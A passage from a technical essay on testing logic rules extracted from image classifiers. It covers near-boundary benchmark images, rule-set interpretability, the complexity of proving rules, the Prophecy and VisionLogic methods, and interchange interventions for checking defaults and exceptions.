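For each rule, Steinmann and colleagues collected "near-boundary" images, which they found by changing one condition or object count in a case that satisfies the rule. For "Empty Seat", these include pictures of a chair with a person. They then trained several models on 25,000 images. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the accuracies on positive and on negative images:

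| Model | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near-boundary images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object labels, small neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Correct object labels, weighted sum | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| Objects from a detector, small neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary image classifier (ResNet-50) | 86.8% | 40.5% |
| Learned concepts, logical rules (DCR) | 82.3% | 48.5% |
| Concepts from CLIP, small neural network | 86.5% | 27.1% |

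All the models except the one in the top row got fewer than 50% of the near-boundary images right, which is worse than guessing, although their balanced accuracies were above 80%. They had mostly learned which objects were relevant, but not how the rule combined them. DCR's logical rules were no better at this, so a model can have the form of a logic program and still miss how the objects are combined.

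Steinmann and colleagues also tested a program-synthesis method, which did better with much less data. It received only 24 images per rule, many of them near-boundary cases. With correct object labels, the programs it found were right on 90.6% of near-boundary images. This fell to 74.5% when the vision-language model Gemma 4 had to recognise the objects, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in labelling them correctly.

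The near-boundary test images are also limited. A model could still recognise a surfing trip from water in the background, for example, and some kinds of near-boundary case have only three images.

COCOLogic-V2 measures whether a model has learned a known rule, but the same idea would work for fidelity. For example, the retrained network's kitchen rule has an exception that applies when bed1 is active and cabinet1 is not. One could collect images on which the exception applies, and others on which just one of its conditions fails, and compare the rules with the network on each group. If the network still output "kitchen" on most images in the first group, the exception would describe the network incorrectly, whatever the overall fidelity.

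### Different rules with the same fidelity

An average over five runs also doesn't show whether the runs produced similar rules. For the traffic signs, NeSyFOLD's rule sets had an average of 418 conditions (standard deviation 79) and used an average of 206 different kernels (standard deviation 28). Differences between the rules could reflect real differences between the networks if each run trained a new one, but if all five runs used the same network, rule sets that rely on different kernels can't all describe what it uses. It would help to report how many kernels the rule sets from one network share, and how often those rule sets give the same answer on images where at least one of them disagrees with the network.

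### Rule-set size as a measure of understanding

Padalkar and colleagues treat a smaller rule set as easier to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes rules hard to use. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues varied how long the rules were, how often they repeated terms, and how many new concepts they defined.

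New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, for both foods and medicines and across the tasks. An abnormality predicate is a new concept. Rule-set size counts "not ab1" as one condition, just like a repeated kernel, but readers also have to find the definition of ab1 and negate it. ERIC's rules have no abnormality predicates. For bedrooms and bathrooms, they have 52 conditions and 11 different kernels, while NeSyFOLD's have 28 conditions and 16 different kernels, so it isn't obvious which set a person would find easier.

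Lage and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and one in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people apply a program faster. Giving ab1 a meaningful name, such as "probably_a_bedroom", might therefore make the rules easier to use without changing their size.

Their participants only had to apply the rules, so the experiments don't show whether short rules help people understand a network. To test that, one could give people the extracted rules and some new images, and ask them to predict the original network's answers. A control group without the rules would show how well people can guess from the images alone. Rules that are too complicated to use would score poorly on this test, as would simple rules that don't match the network.

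## Proving a rule and intervening on its conditions

Proofs and interventions can show more than a rule's agreement with the network on a sample of images. A proof can show that the two agree on every input in a region. Changing an image or an internal unit and observing the result can show whether a condition in the rule affects the network's output.

### What an exception does to a proof

To prove a rule, one has to state it as a claim of the form "whenever the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". The two-unit network outputs "bedroom" when its bed activation b is greater than its bathtub activation t. A unit counts as active above 0.5, so the rule "bedroom :- bed, not bathtub" becomes:

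whenever b > 0.5 and t ≤ 0.5, b > t

This is true for all possible activations, because b is above 0.5 and t is not. That proves the default without any test images. But the program also implies that an image with both units active is a bathroom:

whenever b > 0.5 and t > 0.5, b ≤ t

This is false, because the network outputs "bedroom" when b = 0.9 and t = 0.6. So the default is provably right, although its exception is wrong.

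This can happen because an exception adds a condition to P, which shrinks the region where the default has to hold. Adding an exception can therefore make a false default true, but never make a true one false. The proof of the bedroom rule would still work if "not lamp" were added to it. If the exceptions covered every image, the default would never apply and would be trivially true. Proving a default therefore shows that it has enough exceptions, but not that every exception belongs on the list. Showing that an exception belongs requires a separate proof that the network doesn't output "bedroom" when that exception blocks the rule.

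Nested exceptions increase the number of claims to prove. In the twelve-image example, a bathtub blocks "bedroom" unless there is also a pillow. The default then applies if the bed kernel is active and either the bathtub kernel is inactive or the pillow kernel is active, so there are two claims to prove. The kitchen rule equivalent to 12 flat rules requires proving 12 claims.

### How hard it is to check a rule

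*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check such claims for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is co-NP-complete even when P and Q only require certain numbers to lie in certain ranges. This means that every false rule has a short refutation that is quick to check, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property.

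Once we know which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods can then quickly find an input with that on-off pattern that breaks the rule, or show that there is none. A single pattern with such an input is enough to refute the rule, but confirming it requires showing that no pattern has one, and a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2^n patterns.

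Wurm shows that a general shortcut for checking rules is unlikely by translating logical formulas into networks. Any formula can become a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. If a method could check every rule in polynomial time, P would equal NP, which most researchers don't believe.

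This result is about the worst case, so a rule for a particular large network may still be easy to check. But nobody can guarantee that a check will finish in a reasonable time. The standard VGG16 has 8,192 ReLU units in the two fully connected layers above its last convolutional layer, so a solver has to exclude huge numbers of patterns at once.

Wurm's rules have conditions on the network's inputs, while NeSyFOLD's have conditions on kernels. Conditions on kernels become conditions on inputs if one treats the kernels' feature maps as the inputs to the layers above. ERIC's norm then fits Wurm's framework, because adding up entries that can't be negative gives a linear condition. NeSyFOLD's norm squares the entries, so its rules are not among the types that Wurm considers.

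If feature maps can take any values, a kernel that isn't in the rule can have an arbitrarily high activation and push the network towards another class. A short rule about a large network is therefore almost certainly false as a claim about all possible activations, though it could be true within a limited region of them.

Wurm also shows that it is co-NP-hard to check whether any network could obey every rule in a set, or to check whether the rules allow only one output for each input. No finite set of these range, linear or M-of-N rules can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. Suppose a rule requires the output to be between 0 and 1 whenever the input is. A network that returns its input obeys this rule, but so does one that returns half its input. Narrower ranges would leave less room for such differences but would not eliminate them.

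This limit concerns the network's numerical scores. A ReLU network is linear within each on-off pattern of its units, so a finite list of linear conditions can describe exactly which class it outputs, but the list might need an entry for every pattern.

### Rules that a solver has proved

Wurm writes that nobody seems to have tried to verify extracted rules before, but Gopinath and other researchers had published a method for doing so in 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version of their tool. It works as follows:

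1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations in one layer, either as numbers or as on and off, where "on" means above 0.
2. Label each input with the property to explain, such as the class that the network outputs.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts these labels from the activations. Each path to a leaf with only one label becomes a rule.
4. For a given class, take the rule that covers the most training inputs. Find the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every unit in the layer over these inputs. These ranges form a box.
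5. For each other class, ask a solver called Marabou to find an input in the box for which the network gives that class a higher score. If the solver shows that no such input exists for any of the other classes, it has proved the rule within the box.

If a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the box by restricting the layer to the activations from a single training input. If that proof also fails, it restricts the pixels to that input too. This last attempt always succeeds, but it only proves how the network classifies one image.

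Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits:

| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Conditions | 12 numerical | 15 on-off |
| Training images covered | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on test images | 100% | 94.66% |
| Result of the proof | proved against all nine other digits | proved against 4 to 9, timed out on 0, 1 and 3 |
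| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The proof for 5 is less impressive than it looks. The layer has one unit per digit and is probably the output layer. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other unit except unit 9 to be at most 1,778.3. If these are the network's final scores, the conditions already guarantee that 5 scores higher than eight of the nine other digits, and the solver only had to exclude 9.

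The rule for 2 is more like NeSyFOLD's rules because it combines on-off facts from a hidden layer. The solver could not finish the proof for this rule, even on a small network. About one in 19 test images that met the rule's conditions either wasn't a 2 or was a 2 that the network failed to recognize. A complete proof within the box would not rule out such errors, because a new image can meet the conditions and still have a pixel outside the box.

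For a large model, Gopinath and colleagues report only statistics. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies photographs of cars and trucks correctly. One rule for correct classifications was right on all 277 training images it covered, but its precision on the test images was only 67%. The published percentages imply that the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so picking images at random would also have given 67% precision. The decision tree that produced the rule could choose from 263,168 activations per image but had only 348 training images, which makes accidental patterns very likely.

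Prophecy's rules are flat, so they contain no abnormality predicates. But its solver could help a learner like FOLD-SE-M find missing exceptions. When the solver finds a counterexample to a rule, one could add that input to the table and rerun the learner. The counterexample may not look like a real photograph, though, so an exception for it may never apply in practice.

### Active features and features that decide

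Even a complete proof doesn't show that a condition matters. If an active bed kernel guarantees "bedroom", then so do an active bed kernel and an active lamp kernel together. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, try to pick out the features that matter by starting from the final layer of an image classifier. This layer gives each class k the score

b_k + Σ_j W_kj · z_j

where z_j is the activation of feature j, W_kj is its weight for class k and b_k is a constant. VisionLogic has three steps.

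**Selecting features.** VisionLogic ranks the features by how much they add to the score of the predicted class. It starts from the constants and adds one feature at a time to the scores of all classes, until the predicted class has the highest score. Suppose "bedroom" has a constant of 0 and "bathroom" a constant of 3, and three features add only to "bedroom":

| Image | Bed | Pillow | Lamp | Selected features |
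|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | bed |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | bed, pillow |

On image A, the bed feature alone lifts "bedroom" above 3. On image B, it takes the pillow feature as well.

**Setting thresholds.** Each class has its own threshold for each feature. For a feature with positive activations, the threshold is the lowest activation among the training images of that class on which VisionLogic selected the feature. The pillow feature is equally active on images A and B, so it counts as active on both, even though VisionLogic selected it only on B.

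For each feature that is both active and selected, VisionLogic makes a heatmap of where in the image the feature responds. It blurs boxes around the strongest responses and checks whether the feature is still active. If so, it extends the boxes to weaker responses and tries again. It accepts the first region that switches the feature off.

On ImageNet, many features were active far more often than VisionLogic selected them. In a vision transformer, one feature was active on 78.1% of the images of a class, but VisionLogic selected it on only 10.0%. In another network, the figures for one feature were 93.0% and 9.3%. The thresholds contribute to this gap, because a single image with a low activation can lower the threshold for the whole class.

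This matters for NeSyFOLD because its table records only whether each kernel is active. A kernel that is active on 78.1% of bedrooms and on few other images would look like an excellent condition for "bedroom". The table doesn't show that other kernels would have been enough for the network to answer "bedroom" on most of these images. The resulting rule could have high fidelity even if switching the kernel off rarely changed the network's answer.

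However, a feature that VisionLogic doesn't select may still matter. The pillow feature adds just as much to "bedroom" on image A as on image B. VisionLogic finds one set of features that is enough to reproduce the prediction, but other sets may also be enough.

VisionLogic will also hardly ever select an exception. Features that count against the predicted class come last in the ranking, and a bathtub feature with an activation of 0 adds nothing to any score. If the network outputs "bedroom" partly because there is no bathtub, VisionLogic's explanation will include the bed but not the absence of a bathtub.

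The blurring step provides weaker evidence than one might expect. In tests on 100 images per network, VisionLogic found a region whose blurring switched the feature off for 99.3% of the active, selected features in a vision transformer and 89.9% in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. But in ResNet-50, blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same size switched off 81.4% of them. The regions VisionLogic accepted in ResNet-50 covered a median of 46.3% of the image, and blurring nearly half a photograph often switches a feature off wherever the blur is. The test also doesn't check whether the predicted class changes.

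### Whether the regions help people predict the model

Geng and colleagues tested the accepted regions in a study with 465 participants. People saw images with the model's predictions and then had to predict its output on new images. Some saw no explanations during training, while others saw regions from VisionLogic or from one of three other methods. These are the average results over three sessions:

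| Images | Participants | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with VisionLogic | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 161 | 68% | 85% | yes |
| Otter or beaver | 114 | 89% | 98% | no |
| Kit fox or red fox | 190 | 86% | 84% | no |

The participant numbers cover all five groups. For huskies and wolves, where the model had a bias for people to discover, VisionLogic did significantly better than every alternative. For otters and beavers, it did significantly better than two established methods, ACE and CRAFT, but its difference from no explanation was not significant (p = 0.16). Only 18 people were in the VisionLogic group for this task, and people without explanations already did well. For foxes, no groups differed significantly, and people without explanations had the highest accuracy.

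These results support showing people image regions when a model has a hidden bias. They don't show whether rules would help, because the participants saw boxes on photographs, not predicates or rules.

### Swapping internal states

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) directly tests whether the parts of a proposed explanation have the effects it predicts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first computes x + y at a certain location and then adds z. To test this, we run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the state at that location. We then run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at that location with the recorded one. If the location holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

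Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the network's output matches the hypothesis for every such swap, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler model whose parts have the same effects as the network's corresponding parts. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that match.

This test can detect differences that fidelity misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network for logical "and" that meets its ordinary training objective but matches the hypothesis on only 81.25% of swaps. Geiger and colleagues also used the test to compare two larger models, both language models trained to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. The model with 88% accuracy partly followed the steps of a logical procedure for the task, while the one with 46% did not.

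### Testing the default and the exception separately

In the rule "bedroom :- bed, not ab1", with "ab1 :- bathtub", the exception is a bathtub. In a convolutional network, one can test this exception by replacing the bathtub kernel's whole feature map for a bedroom with the same kernel's map from a photograph of a bathroom. The other kernels in that layer keep their values, and the later layers then compute the output.

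In the two-unit network, each map is a single number, so we can work out the results by hand:

| What the swap tests | b and t before | Swapped in | Rule's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, adding a bed | 0.1, 0.3 | b = 0.9 | bedroom | bedroom |
| Default, removing a bed | 0.8, 0.2 | b = 0.1 | bathroom | bathroom |
| Exception, clearly visible bathtub | 0.8, 0.2 | t = 0.9 | bathroom | bathroom |
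| Exception, partly hidden bathtub | 0.8, 0.2 | t = 0.6 | bathroom | bedroom |
| Threshold, bed stays inactive | 0.1, 0.3 | b = 0.4 | bathroom | bedroom |

The default passes both of its tests. The exception passes only when the bathtub activation is higher than the bed activation. In the last row, the bed unit is inactive before and after the swap, so the rule's output stays the same, but the network's output changes. Swaps like this test whether the threshold is in the right place.

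The default and the exception need separate scores because few randomly chosen swaps would trigger the exception, just as few ordinary test images do. A better way to score the exception would be to take only images on which the default applies, switch the exception on, and count how often the network stops outputting "bedroom".

Some of these changes could happen only because the swap creates an unusual combination of activations. As a control, one could swap in the bathtub kernel's map from another image without a bathtub, which should leave the output unchanged. One can also run the test in reverse by replacing the bathtub map with an inactive one in an image that the exception blocks. If the exception is right, the network should then output "bedroom". With the nested exception for pillows, activating the bathtub kernel should not change the output while the pillow kernel is active.

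Swaps can also settle questions that the table of facts leaves open. For example, one can swap the "tiles" and "bathtub" kernels separately, even if they are active on exactly the same images. If the output changes only when the tiles kernel is swapped, an exception based on the bathtub kernel uses the wrong kernel. If the output changes only when both are swapped, the network relies on the pair, and an exception based on only one is incomplete.

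### Looking for the abnormality predicate

The swaps above test the conditions of the exception but not ab1 itself. Once the exception for pillows is included, ab1 stands for "bathtub and no pillow". The network might combine these two facts into one state and use it as evidence against "bedroom", or it might never combine them, in which case ab1 is only a convenient way to write the rule. Finding out requires searching the later layers for a state that behaves like ab1.

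The search requires a mapping between the network's states and the values of ab1. The simplest mappings assign ab1 to particular units. Because networks often spread information over many units, researchers usually allow linear mappings, which can assign ab1 to a direction in activation space. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a linear mapping to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

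Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on the mapping, the search can always succeed. They assume that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough units and layers to fit the steps of the algorithm
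- the network gives the right outputs for the task

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, this is because each input produces a different state, so a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can assign "ab1 is true" to whichever states the algorithm requires and translate each swap into a state that produces the right output.

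An unrestricted search would not show whether a network actually uses an exception. The twelve-image table led to two programs with the same outputs, one with abnormality predicates and one without. If a network also had those outputs and met the assumptions, the search could confirm both programs.

The problem was worse in experiments than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which two people are introduced, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other. Language models with random weights couldn't do the task, but with a flexible non-linear mapping they matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in trained models.

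### Replies to the objection

Sutter and colleagues found that the match was poor when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the data used to fit the mapping. The mapping had apparently learned about particular names instead of a step that the model performs for any name.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the mapping is extremely complicated, because the mapping still lets one control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. A mapping that is foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do that. They see this as a partial reason to prefer linear mappings, but expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

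Keeping each concept in its own group of units also helps. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study networks built this way in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They prove that one can re-describe the units within each group, or move them around, without breaking any causal abstraction built on those groups. A re-description that mixes the groups breaks at least one such abstraction.

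For example, suppose x1 stands for "bed" and x2 for "bathtub", and someone replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ. Switching "bed" off now means copying the value of x2 into y1, so it requires knowing the value of "bathtub". NeSyFOLD-G has a related problem. Its groups of kernels can overlap, so swapping the maps for the "bed" group may also change another predicate.

The objection has little force against swaps of individual kernels, because the rule learner has already fixed which kernel each condition refers to and nobody can adjust the mapping to get the desired result. The objection does matter for ab1, where someone has to search for the right state. A fair search would fit a simple mapping on some images and test it on others, preferably including kinds of rooms that weren't in the first set. It would also run the same search on an untrained network and on a rival program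 with the same outputs. If those searches did equally well, the match would be no evidence that the network uses the exception.

### What nobody has reported yet

The papers that introduced ERIC, NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT don't report any such swaps for their rules. VisionLogic changes images, but only to see whether a feature switches off. The closest test was on GPT-2's attention features, where adding copies of a suppressing token weakened the output feature. It tested something like an exception, but for single features rather than the model's final output.

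*CAuSE* (2025) trains an explanation model to match a classifier's output probabilities when both undergo corresponding interchange interventions. Its explanations are sentences rather than default rules.

Testing NeSyFOLD's rules would require no new training. The bed exception to the kitchen rule would be a good place to start. One could take photographs that the network classifies as kitchens, with cabinet2 active and both bed1 and cabinet1 inactive, then swap in the bed1 map from a bedroom photograph and count how often the network stops outputting "kitchen".
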